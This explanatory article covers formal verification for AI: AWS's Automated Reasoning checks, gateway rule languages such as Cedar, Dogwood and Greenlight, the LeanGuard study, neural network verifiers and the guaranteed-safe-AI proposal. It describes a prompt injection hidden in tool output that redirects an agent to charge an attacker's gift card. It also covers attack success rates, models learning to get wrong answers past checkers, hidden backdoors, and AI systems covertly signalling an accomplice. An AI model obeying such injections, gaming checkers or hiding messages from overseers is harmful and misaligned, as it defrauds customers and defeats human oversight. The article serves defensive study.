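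Requiring unanimity also did little to make approvals more reliable. With a single translation, the service approved 332 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. When three language models had to agree, these numbers fell to 163 and 13, so the share of approvals that were wrong rose slightly, from 6.2 percent to 7.4. In the later version, requiring agreement lowered that share from 7.8 percent to 5.6. Many of the remaining errors probably come from faulty rules or from misreadings that all the language models share, and a vote cannot remove either kind.

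Bayless and colleagues also tried language models as judges, without a solver. Three models read the automatically extracted rules instead of the document, and all three had to agree to approve an answer. They approved 259 correct answers and 18 others, so 6.5 percent of their approvals were wrong. On this benchmark, formal rules helped about as much when language models read them as when a solver did. The solver still has an advantage because its output identifies the rules behind a verdict, and an outsider with a theorem prover can rederive the verdict from the translated claim.

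### Withheld approvals

A low approval rate matters less if companies can still make use of the answers that fail. An and colleagues expect companies to pass these answers to a support agent or have the language model revise them. In a test with policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent. "Satisfiable" answers benefited most, because the solver's two scenarios show which condition is missing.

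A language model that repeatedly revises its answer may learn to get a wrong answer past the checker. The 14 questions that the documents did not answer test for this, since any approval is a mistake. After up to ten revisions, AWS's service approved one answer, while the four alternative methods, which all used language models as judges, approved between 9 and 14. This is a large difference, although it comes from a small sample.

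Concrete counterexamples seem to make the feedback effective. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, asked a language model 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in particular situations. A solver accepted 36 of its first answers. The number rose to 52 when the feedback also identified the violated requirements, and to 64 when it included a counterexample from the solver. The solver again checked the answers against rules that a language model had translated.

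Human review of the rules helps too. After people spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11. Wrong approvals fell from two to none. AWS reports this as 100 percent soundness, but only 18 cases could have produced a wrong approval, and about two thirds of the tests had already been used in making the corrections. Even if all 18 cases had been new, zero errors would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 15 percent.

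### How accurate is the translation?

These figures describe the whole pipeline, so they don't show how often the translation is right. A mistranslation may lead to "satisfiable" or "translation ambiguous", neither of which AWS's main measure counts as an error.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and cites a benchmark of translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems to a computer. GPT-4o's translations were well-formed 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of them had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. For temporal logic, which expresses requirements about order such as "the user must log in before reading the data", leading language models write well-formed formulas more than 90 percent of the time. Dantas and colleagues found no study of open-ended tasks in which the meaning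 was wrong less than 10 percent of the time. Some tools ask the user to clarify ambiguous requirements, which reduces the errors but does not eliminate them.

The PDDL figures are low partly because the task is harder than AWS's. A planning problem has to describe every relevant object, the starting situation and the goal, and a program compares the whole description with a reference version. AWS's language models only have to fill in a few variables that somebody has already described. GPT-4o is also an old model. Dantas and colleagues give the PDDL figures their lowest certainty rating because they come from a single benchmark. The large difference between well-formed and correct formulas is more informative than the exact numbers. Software can detect syntax errors, but it has no reference version of a company's handbook to compare the meaning with.

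In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a check that needs no reference formula. A language model formalises a sentence, translates the formula back into English and formalises that English version, and a solver compares the two formulas. If they differ, at least one step went wrong, but the translation may still be wrong even if they match. For example, a language model that reads "if" as "only if" will write "only if" in its English version and then produce the same formula again. In Hall and Eiers' study, all 64 requirements for the dialysis machine passed such a round trip. For a pump that delivers painkillers, 135 of 144 requirements passed at first, and the rest passed after one round of repairs.

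### From "definitively verify" to "up to 99%"

From the start, AWS's advertising claimed much more than its documentation did. AWS wrote in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) that its tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy" and "definitively verify" compliance with a policy. That describes the solver's step but not the translation before it. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said on stage that the service could check whether "the factual statements made by models are accurate", according to ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*. Peter van der Putten, who heads an AI lab at the software company Pegasystems and teaches at Leiden University, told ITPro that the service was no "generic silver bullet" and suited narrow domains with known rules.

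AWS added an accuracy claim when it released the service on 6 August 2025. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" but does not define accuracy or name a test. Most readers would take the phrase to mean that the service recognizes 99 of every 100 correct answers. In the paper that followed in November, it recognized fewer than 16 of every 100. The only measure in the paper that reaches 99 percent is based on the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, so the advertised figure probably refers to that measure, though AWS may have used a different test.

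AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), gives a figure below 100 percent, which is at least more honest than saying "definitively". But it also describes the method as "fundamentally different from probabilistic reasoning methods", although the first step relies on language models and produces a confidence score. According to AWS's documentation, the service returns findings but does not block anything, and the customer's own software determines what happens next. A September article in Fortune (2025) nevertheless credited the service with filtering true from untrue statements.

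The broad claims continued in February 2026, when Byron Cook told All Things Distributed that the service lets customers "prove correctness for their own AI outputs". AWS also writes, on an undated page for start-ups, that automated reasoning "never asserts something it cannot prove". That sentence is consistent with the 13 wrong approvals in the 2025 test only if "something" means the translated formula and not the chatbot's answer.

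The documentation also lists practical limits that the announcements leave out. The service works only in American English. It cannot check an answer while the language model is still producing it, and it does not detect off-topic answers. Bayless and colleagues report that each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is a long wait in a conversation.

### Who uses the checks

The customer example in AWS's launch post comes from PwC, a consultancy that worked with AWS on software for power cuts. A language model drafts a utility's response plan, the service checks the plan against the utility's policies, and a result of "invalid" or "satisfiable" leads to a rewrite. PwC's Matt Wood praised "mathematically assessed safeguards", but the post gives no error rates and does not name a utility. An and colleagues mention uses in education, finance and logistics but give no results either.

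A finance project by two AWS researchers does report figures, but they are not evidence about the solver, because no solver checked the answers. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) used the service to translate accounting and regulatory requirements into formal rules, then put those rules into a language model's instructions as guidance. The word "verified" in the system's full name, Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence, is therefore misleading. The system answered 94.7 percent of a set of financial questions correctly, 4.3 percentage points more than without the rules. A simple document search scored 52.4 percent, and most of the improvement over it came from giving the language model a calculator and other tools. Van der Putten had asked in 2024 why companies would not simply give the rules to the language model, and for this task, doing so worked quite well.

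### Rules with more than one meaning

Formalisation often reveals that the original text is unclear. Ryanair's refund policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions. The language model turned these into separate rules, so a passenger who was denied boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund, and the service returned "impossible". A human reader understands that the exceptions take precedence, and a reviewer can add them to the first rule.

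Another sentence has no such obvious fix. Passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether that includes passengers who waited and then flew. Only the airline can decide, so a better translator would not help. Cook's three challenges for reliable AI include agreeing on the rules as well as translating them.

Hall and Eiers looked for such ambiguities systematically in their 64 dialysis requirements. They had a language model formalise each requirement five times and used a solver to compare the results. Twelve requirements, or 19 percent, produced formulas with different meanings. In one example, the fluid has to stay between 33°C and 40°C. One formula included both end points, another excluded both, and a third included only the upper one. The solver found the exact temperatures at which the formulas differed, and the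 language model used these to rewrite the requirement.

After rewriting, all twelve requirements produced consistent formulas. This shows the new sentences are clear, but they may not match what the manufacturer intended. A language model can make the text exclude 33°C whether or not that temperature is safe for the patient, so a person reviews the new wording.

The solver found no contradictions among the 64 requirements, but it flagged two as redundant. One of them, number 11, applies when the pressure in the line that returns blood to the patient falls below a lower limit. Number 55 requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If the machine always meets number 55, number 11 can never apply. But a faulty machine may not meet number 55, and deleting number 11 would remove the rule for that situation. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer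 to look again.

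## Can logic limit what an AI agent does?

An AI agent's actions are easier to reason about than its words. When a shop's support agent wants to refund a customer, it sends the payment software a tool call, a structured request with a name, fields and values:

refund(order = 4417, amount = 60)

This looks much like a request to read a file in the cloud, which also has fixed fields for the principal, the action and the resource. A rule can refer to the amount directly, so no language model has to interpret anything when the call arrives. Somebody still has to translate the company's policy from English into rules, but only once, and people can review the rules before the agent starts work. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, by contrast, have to translate every answer a chatbot gives. On its page for start-ups, AWS recommends those checks for chatbots and a separate layer of protection for agents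 that book appointments or process refunds.

### From a handbook to a rule

Suppose the shop's handbook reads "Support may give small refunds without asking a manager". Before anyone can turn this into a rule, the shop has to decide how much is small, and whether the limit applies to one payment, one order or one customer. It settles on $100 and adds that the order must belong to the customer the agent is serving:

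allow refund(order, amount) if owner(order) = customer and amount ≤ 100

A solver can now check claims about every possible call. The claim "no refund exceeds $100" holds, because violating it would take an amount that is both at most 100 and more than 100. The claim "every refund pays the customer something" is false, and the solver might return the counterexample amount = −50, which some payment software would treat as a charge. The shop therefore adds a condition that the amount be positive.

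The rule still treats each call separately. If a customer returns three $40 items from one order on different days, each refund passes, although together they come to $120. If the shop meant $100 per order, the rule needs to take account of earlier refunds. Write paid(order) for the total already refunded:

allow refund(order, amount) if owner(order) = customer and amount > 0 and paid(order) + amount ≤ 100

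After a refund of $60, this rule allows another $40 but not another $50. The total starts at zero, and every call that the rule allows leaves it at $100 or less. By induction, the total never exceeds $100, however many calls the agent makes and in whatever order. Testing could not establish this, because a sequence of calls can be arbitrarily long. But the proof assumes that every refund goes through the rule and that the recorded total is right.

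The shop needs the proof about the rule only once, before the agent goes live. To enforce the rule on a particular call, a program plugs the call's numbers into it. This takes no solver, so a refund doesn't have to wait for a solver or fail because it timed out, which was a constant worry with S3 Block Public Access.

### Cedar and Dogwood

AgentCore is AWS's platform for building and running agents. In December 2025, AWS announced Policy in AgentCore, which blocks unauthorized actions through "deterministic controls that operate outside of the agent code", according to its *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025). When the agent proposes a tool call, a gateway between the agent and its tools accepts or rejects it. Once a customer attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway blocks everything the policy does not explicitly allow.

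The policies are in the authorisation language Cedar. AWS explains on its security blog that the approach can scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. This is a sensible principle, because nobody can list everything a language model might do, but a person can read a few pages of Cedar, and the language is precise enough for a solver to analyse. S&P Global (2026) noted in January that AWS was previewing a feature that generates Cedar from a description in ordinary language, so customers don't have to write it themselves.

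A Cedar policy applies only to the current request, so it can express the shop's first rule but can't calculate the running total by itself. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on what an agent has already done. Existing Cedar policies still work in Dogwood. Dogwood rules can require one call to come before another, limit how often an agent does something, or cap a cumulative amount. Wiggers reports in *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* that AgentCore Policy supports the language but that the open-source reference interpreter is not ready for production use.

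In one example from the AWS documentation, an agent may transfer money to an account only if it has retrieved that account's balance within the past hour. The gateway compares the account number in the tool's earlier response with the number in the new request. This would stop the agent from sending money to an account number it had made up. The rule does not limit the amount or establish who owns the account, so a bank would need further rules for both.

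A rule's effect also depends on how much history it covers. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that each rule applies to the events in a "policy session". If the shop starts a new session for every conversation, a $100 limit based on session history resets when the customer comes back next week. To enforce a limit over the whole life of an order, the shop would have to keep the total in its order database and pass it to the rule.

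### Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, which went into preview on 1 December 2026, helps companies write such rules and check them before use. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how it works:

1. A team chooses which tools and network destinations the agent may use. Greenlight blocks all others.
2. A language model drafts policies from material the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
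3. Automated reasoning looks for conflicts between the rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed rule would block, then accepts or rejects it.
5. Greenlight deploys the approved policies to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both are outside the agent, which cannot change them.

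For example, one of the shop's rules might allow refunds of up to $100 without approval, while another requires a manager to approve any refund on an opened item. These rules conflict when a customer returns opened headphones that cost $60. A solver can find this case without anyone having to think of it first, but only the shop can decide which rule takes precedence.

Frank Dickson, chief analyst at Dickson Research, told CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that Greenlight is new in how it checks the rules themselves. Its solver checks every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. For instance, an agent that can read customer records and email outsiders can leak the records, even if the company had a good reason for granting each permission. Dickson also credits Greenlight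 with rules that depend on earlier events in a task, though Dogwood had offered those since August. He said enforcing rules outside the agent is not new. AgentCore Policy already did it, and in April Microsoft released an open-source toolkit that also acts as a gatekeeper.

A gateway also offers some protection against prompt injection, which AWS's Automated Reasoning checks do not. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech, told CBINEWS that a gateway can stop a forbidden action even if a misleading instruction tricked the agent into attempting it.

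### Does a 0.1 percent error rate ruin a long task?

At the launch, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that companies can't otherwise trust agents with long tasks. He said that an error rate of 0.1 percent over 1,000 loops leaves "about a 35% success rate" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). His figure is nearly right, because if each loop succeeds with probability 0.999, all 1,000 succeed with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 36.8 percent.

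Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. Agents' errors may well cluster, because an agent that misreads its task at the start will probably go wrong repeatedly. If one run in ten contains ten errors and the other nine contain none, the error rate is still 0.1 percent per step, but 90 percent of the runs are free of errors. Without any assumption about independence, that error rate is compatible with every success rate from 0 to 99.9 percent.

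Garman's calculation also assumes that a single error ruins the task. If the agent or its software detects and corrects nine errors out of ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.01 percent, and the chance of success rises to about 90 percent.

More importantly for Greenlight, a gateway can stop only errors that break a rule. If the shop owes a customer $40 and the agent refunds $60, the refund is wrong but within the limit. Suppose half of an agent's errors break a rule and the agent recovers every time the gateway blocks it. Under Garman's other assumptions, the success rate would rise from 37 percent to about 61 percent. If the agent doesn't recover, blocking the call prevents the damage but leaves the task unfinished. The calculation is a reason to limit what an agent can do in high-stakes work, but it doesn't show that Greenlight makes long tasks succeed.

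### What LeanGuard measured

An academic project from November 2026 measured both effects. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a gateway whose rules are programs in the proof language Lean. Permits (P) say which actions are allowed at all, requirements (R) add conditions, and forbids (F) rule actions out. The gateway allows a call exactly when this formula is true:

(P₁ or P₂ or …) and (R₁ and R₂ and …) and not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and no relevant rule ran into an error

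The last condition matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the order is "not already refunded", and the order's status can't be read. LeanGuard refuses the call, whereas a carelessly written program might treat the missing status as "not refunded" and pay.

Rules can also refer to the past, such as whether the agent looked up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of such rules separately from the code that evaluates them, and proved in Lean that the code matches the definition for every rule and every history. Lean checks this proof when somebody builds the policy, so individual calls need no proof.

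The gateway takes its facts from the company's database and its own record of earlier events, never from claims made by the agent or a web page. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to exchange an item, and a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the account. A confirmation can be used only once and only for the exact action the customer saw.

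The researchers tested LeanGuard with five fairly small Qwen language models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. A language model drafted the 45 rules and people corrected them. Without a guard, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect, in 28 of 1,390 runs, while none did with LeanGuard.

As the paper acknowledges, that zero was certain in advance, because "forbidden" here means "refused by LeanGuard's rules". The effect on the agent's success rate was less predictable. When the agent learned only that a call had not gone through, the rate fell from 72.7 percent without LeanGuard to 68.9 percent. When LeanGuard also told it which rule it had broken and gave a hint, the rate was 70.9 percent, and the difference from the unguarded agents was no longer statistically significant. Success on the shop tasks still fell by about eight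 percentage points.

When a call is blocked, Lean can also search for a correction. In a replay of such calls, 252 had failed because of a wrong value in a field. For 88 of these, Lean found a similar call and proved that the rules allow it, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the order's original payment method. The researchers ran this search only on replayed calls, so nobody knows how much it would help a working agent.

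They also used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Direct attacks put the harmful instruction in the user's request, and indirect attacks hide it in material the agent reads.

| DTap result | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The top two rows need to be read alongside the bottom one, because in this test LeanGuard let agents read data but not change any. They could not book a trip or place a trade for an attacker or a customer. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the protection a more practical policy would give. The telecom tasks are the best evidence in LeanGuard's favour, since few of them require changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, and agents completed as many ordinary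 tasks as before.

In the attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard let through no calls that changed anything. The harm was in the text of the agent's reply, such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement of company policy. Limiting actions can't prevent this. Checks on text could, but they are much less reliable.

LeanGuard also refused 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, which let an agent run any program on a computer. Such a call has a name and a field, but the field contains a whole program, and checking the program's text against a rule may reveal little about its effects. The comparison with access policies therefore works well for refunds but badly for an agent that writes and runs code. Greenlight is available for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. For these agents, limits on network destinations may do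 more good than rules about individual commands.

### What the guarantee rests on

A gateway can enforce its rules only on the calls that reach it. In *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, AWS writes that "every call passes through" the gateway, which is true only if the customer has given the agent no other route to its tools. According to Dickson, AWS is open about this in its documentation. Greenlight's permissions analysis covers the gateway that the customer names, and does not confirm that the agent cannot reach another one. The customer therefore has to establish separately that the agent has no other route, for example by running it in a sandbox that blocks all other connections.

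The tools must also return accurate information. The shop's rule gets the owner of order 4417 and the amount already refunded from the order database. If the database is wrong, the gateway will correctly apply the rule to false information. Dickson gives the example of an identity check that returns "verified" by mistake, an error that Greenlight's proofs do not cover. A tool did record false information in LeanGuard's tests, where a language model stood in for the screen on which customers confirm an action. It sometimes recorded approvals that the customer had not given in that form, including one that left out the customer's limit on the payment.

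Finally, the rules have to match what the company means. Greenlight cannot determine who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies that information, and a rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another. Bellamkonda notes that a finance department can easily set a limit on refunds, but that a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. Security, legal, communications and finance staff also have to agree on the rules first. Dickson adds that in most companies, policies are scattered across folders and the memories of a few long-serving employees, with exceptions that nobody wrote down. He says that mathematics can prove that such a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right one.

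Greenlight tries to fill some of these gaps by inferring rules from an agent's earlier behaviour. This could recover an exception that everyone follows but nobody recorded, or it could turn a habitual mistake into a rule. If the agent has been refunding delivery charges for months against company policy, the logs alone will not show that this was wrong, so the reviewer has to notice it.

Garman told the launch audience that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation", or of an agent breaking a specified rule. The claim about breaking rules is defensible if every call passes through the gateway and the tools return accurate information. But misinterpretation is still possible because a language model drafts the rules from English, and formal translations of English are often well-formed but wrong. Human review reduces that risk without removing it. *AWS greenlights autonomous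 AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) also attributes to AWS the idea that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any other, so companies need to test each rule only once. But a proof covers every scenario in the formal model at once, and the company needs a new proof whenever it changes a rule or adds a tool.

AWS's documentation is much more careful than its launch. Dickson praises a page that lists the assumptions behind each kind of result, including how the analysis handles rounding and which checks can end without an answer. Block Public Access has never had a single page like this. Readers still have to act on these assumptions, and Dickson advises companies to treat every result of the form "verified, provided that …" as a list of things to check for themselves.

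Bellamkonda wants to know what happens when an agent tries something that no rule anticipated. If no rule permits the tool, the default settings block the call. The harder case is a permitted tool used in a situation nobody foresaw, such as a $60 refund to a customer the shop suspects of fraud. The shop's rule allows the refund, so the gateway lets it through without requiring approval.

### Plans to use it

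Greenlight's early customers have announced plans rather than results. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing software, wants to check that its agents follow the thousands of policies lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks, and to record the reasons for each decision. Delta Air Lines plans to verify that its agents follow airline policy. Mzekandaba lists Accenture, PwC, Salesforce and ServiceNow among more than a dozen other companies "looking to use" the service. Dickson warns that such commitments differ from proof in production.

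Evidence of use would include how many calls Greenlight blocks, how many of those blocks are mistakes, and how often an agent causes harm while following every rule. Customers could begin to collect some of this evidence without risk, because AgentCore can run a policy in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked. Dickson recommends starting that way and giving each rule a named owner, as companies do with firewall rules.

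Greenlight may also take more work to adopt than the one-click Access Analyzer. It starts with the prompt "govern my agent", but Garman told AWS's partner companies that customers "need your help" to put the new tools into practice, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. AWS is selling Greenlight as a way to let agents work without a person checking each step, but Dickson advises keeping a person involved in any action that can't be undone until the rules have earned trust.

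## Can anything be proved about the model itself?

Checks on a chatbot's answers or an agent's tool calls examine only the neural network's output. Some researchers try to prove properties of the network itself. Most of their results concern one property, local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the output.

A small colour picture can be stored as 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a network labels one such picture "ship", a verifier can try to prove that the network gives the same label to every variant in which each number differs by at most two. There are about 10²¹⁴⁷ of these variants, far too many to test.

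### Bounds and cases

Many networks consist of layers of simple units. A unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. It passes on the sum if that is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. Here is a network with one input, x, and two such units:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. A quick method is to bound each unit separately: each outputs at most 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the two units never output 1 together. A verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0 and y is at most 1. If x is zero or negative, the first unit outputs 0 and y is again at most 1, so the claim holds in both cases.

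The tool α,β-CROWN combines bounds and case splits in this way. It won the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each unit that might output either zero or something positive can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. SMT solvers face the same exponential growth, and one competitor, NeuralSAT, is built like an SMT solver.

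### How large a network can be

Thirteen tools took part in 2026, on 30 sets of problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 25 sets a year earlier. These are some of the networks from 2026 (parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training):

| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs |
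|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| Label small pictures, using a transformer (the design behind language models) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Label small pictures, using a conventional design | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Label photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

This table lists networks that people have posed problems about, whether or not a tool solved them. Parameter counts can exaggerate the difficulty, because some of the 18 problems about the largest network involve changing only a single pixel. The transformers' designers made them unusually shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them. The largest language models have at least a thousand times as many parameters as any network in the table.

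Kaulen's own contribution to the problem sets gives a better idea of what the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, can do. He trained six picture classifiers to be provably robust, then ran the tool on 10,000 pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. One network labelled 83.5 percent of the pictures correctly, and the tool proved 66.0 percent of the labels both correct and robust to changes of up to two steps. Another network of the same design labelled 57.2 percent correctly, and the tool proved 35.5 percent both correct and robust to changes of up to eight steps. About 5 percent of all runs timed out, but 14 percent did for one of the wider networks.

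Verifiers have bugs too, so a tool loses 150 points for a wrong result and earns 10 for a right one. As with SMT solvers, a counterexample is easier to check than a claim that none exists, so some problems contain counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. The second-place tool, vibecheck, has code that an AI system wrote over two months.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules for counterexamples that only just violate a property. They write that the new rules still can't settle every borderline case independently of the software running the network.

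For small networks that control machines, tools can prove properties more useful than robustness. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether a control system stays within its safety limits from every starting state in a given range. The networks in these problems have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

### Randomized smoothing

Another method works on much larger networks because it never looks inside them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described it in 2019 in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Instead of labelling a picture once, the system labels many copies, each with random noise added to every colour value, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the top label has a probability of at least pA and every other label has at most pB, no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the result:

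R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 2.33 for 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula assumes the worst case, a flat boundary between "stop sign" and everything else, because no other shape lets a smaller change to the picture alter the result. If 99 percent of the noisy copies fall on the stop-sign side of a flat boundary, the picture must be 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from it, a distance of 1.16. If the picture moves less than that, more than half of the copies still fall on the stop-sign side, so "stop sign" still wins the vote.

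Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to a distance of 1.16 could turn one colour value from 0 to 1. If the attacker changed all 150,528 values of a photograph equally, each could change by only 0.003, which is less than one step out of 255.

The certificate is also statistical, because nobody knows pA exactly. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to about 1.9. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, so it is lost if somebody saves time by running the network once without noise.

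### The same answer and a harmless answer

Robustness means the output stays the same, whether or not it is right. A network that labels every picture "ship" is perfectly robust. A chatbot is just as robust if it recommends the same dangerous dose of a medicine however the patient words the question.

Text also lacks a good measure of a small change. Adding "do not" to "take this with alcohol" changes very little text but reverses the advice, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning unchanged. Researchers tried to deal with this in the competition's sentence classifier, which is meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers generated rewordings of each question and used a language model to turn them into lists of numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those lists, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives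 the right label at every point in the box.

Such a proof covers a classifier with 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produces its inputs. It also doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box. Even when the classifier correctly recognises the question, another program still has to answer it truthfully.

It is easier to bound how often a full-sized language model fails. Suppose a company randomly samples 10,000 of its users' questions and finds that none gets a harmful answer. It can then be 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.03 percent, without needing access to the network. But at a million questions a day, that bound still allows up to 300 harmful answers daily. It also relies on somebody judging all 10,000 answers correctly, and it does not apply to attackers, who choose their questions carefully.

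Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

For some tasks, though, a proof about the network is unnecessary because anyone can check its output. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses the example of Sudoku, where a completed grid is correct if it keeps the given digits and every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. One neural network solved 98.3 percent of puzzles like those it was trained on, but only 3.2 percent of puzzles with fewer given digits. Another tried 4,096 candidate solutions per puzzle and still failed on about a tenth of the harder ones. GPT-5, by now an old model, solved 33 percent of one difficult set. A checker that applies these rules can reject every wrong grid, so any grid it accepts is correct.

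Kong and colleagues recommend this division of labour when the rules are precise, checking takes little effort and mistakes have serious consequences. Many scheduling and configuration tasks meet these conditions. Judging whether advice is harmless does not, because the rules for it are not precise.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

A group of seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the solver developer Clark Barrett, want to extend output checking to much harder tasks. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems with three parts:

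- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a chemical tank that must never get hotter than 50 degrees. According to the world model, each minute of heating raises the temperature by between 0 and 2 degrees. The tank is at 43 degrees, and the AI system proposes to heat it for three minutes. The temperature can reach at most 49, so the verifier approves. It would reject four minutes, which could take the tank to 51, even if 47 is much more likely. The verifier needs no information about the neural network that made the proposal. But if the heater can actually add 3 degrees a minute, the proof would still be valid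 even though the approved plan could take the tank to 52.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer can also hide a backdoor in a network so that finding it without the trigger is cryptographically hard. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with bridges in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

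The proposal accepts a proof that the probability of harm is below some limit, as well as a proof that failure is impossible. It also accepts an estimate that is certain to converge on the right limit if the computer runs long enough. Martinez Suñe made this point in reply to a critic who described the aim as a failure rate of zero. The paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. It sets level 8 as the minimum for strong guarantees. At that level, the verifier can measure how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

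Uncertainty about the world model limits how long a guarantee can last. Even a small chance that the model is wrong at each step adds up over a long plan, as in Garman's calculation about agents' errors.

### Can anyone write down what harm is?

The proposal acknowledges how hard it is to write the specification, using the example of a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then someone has to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler stand-in, such as a list of banned topics, may work until a capable system starts to optimise against it.

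Critics add that some harms depend on what people do with an answer. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when somebody posts it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know how people will use its answers.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, largely accepts this objection for chatbots. She writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She considers the approach a better fit for electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that science understands well, where a specification can simply rule out certain states, such as a tank temperature above 50 degrees. She also says the approach aims to contain large neural networks rather than guarantee anything about them.

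Containment also has to prevent hidden messages. An AI system could choose among several correct answers in a way that passes information to an accomplice. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The system could then either give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical questions have exactly one correct answer, so she would also accept a looser limit on how much information the choice of answer can convey.

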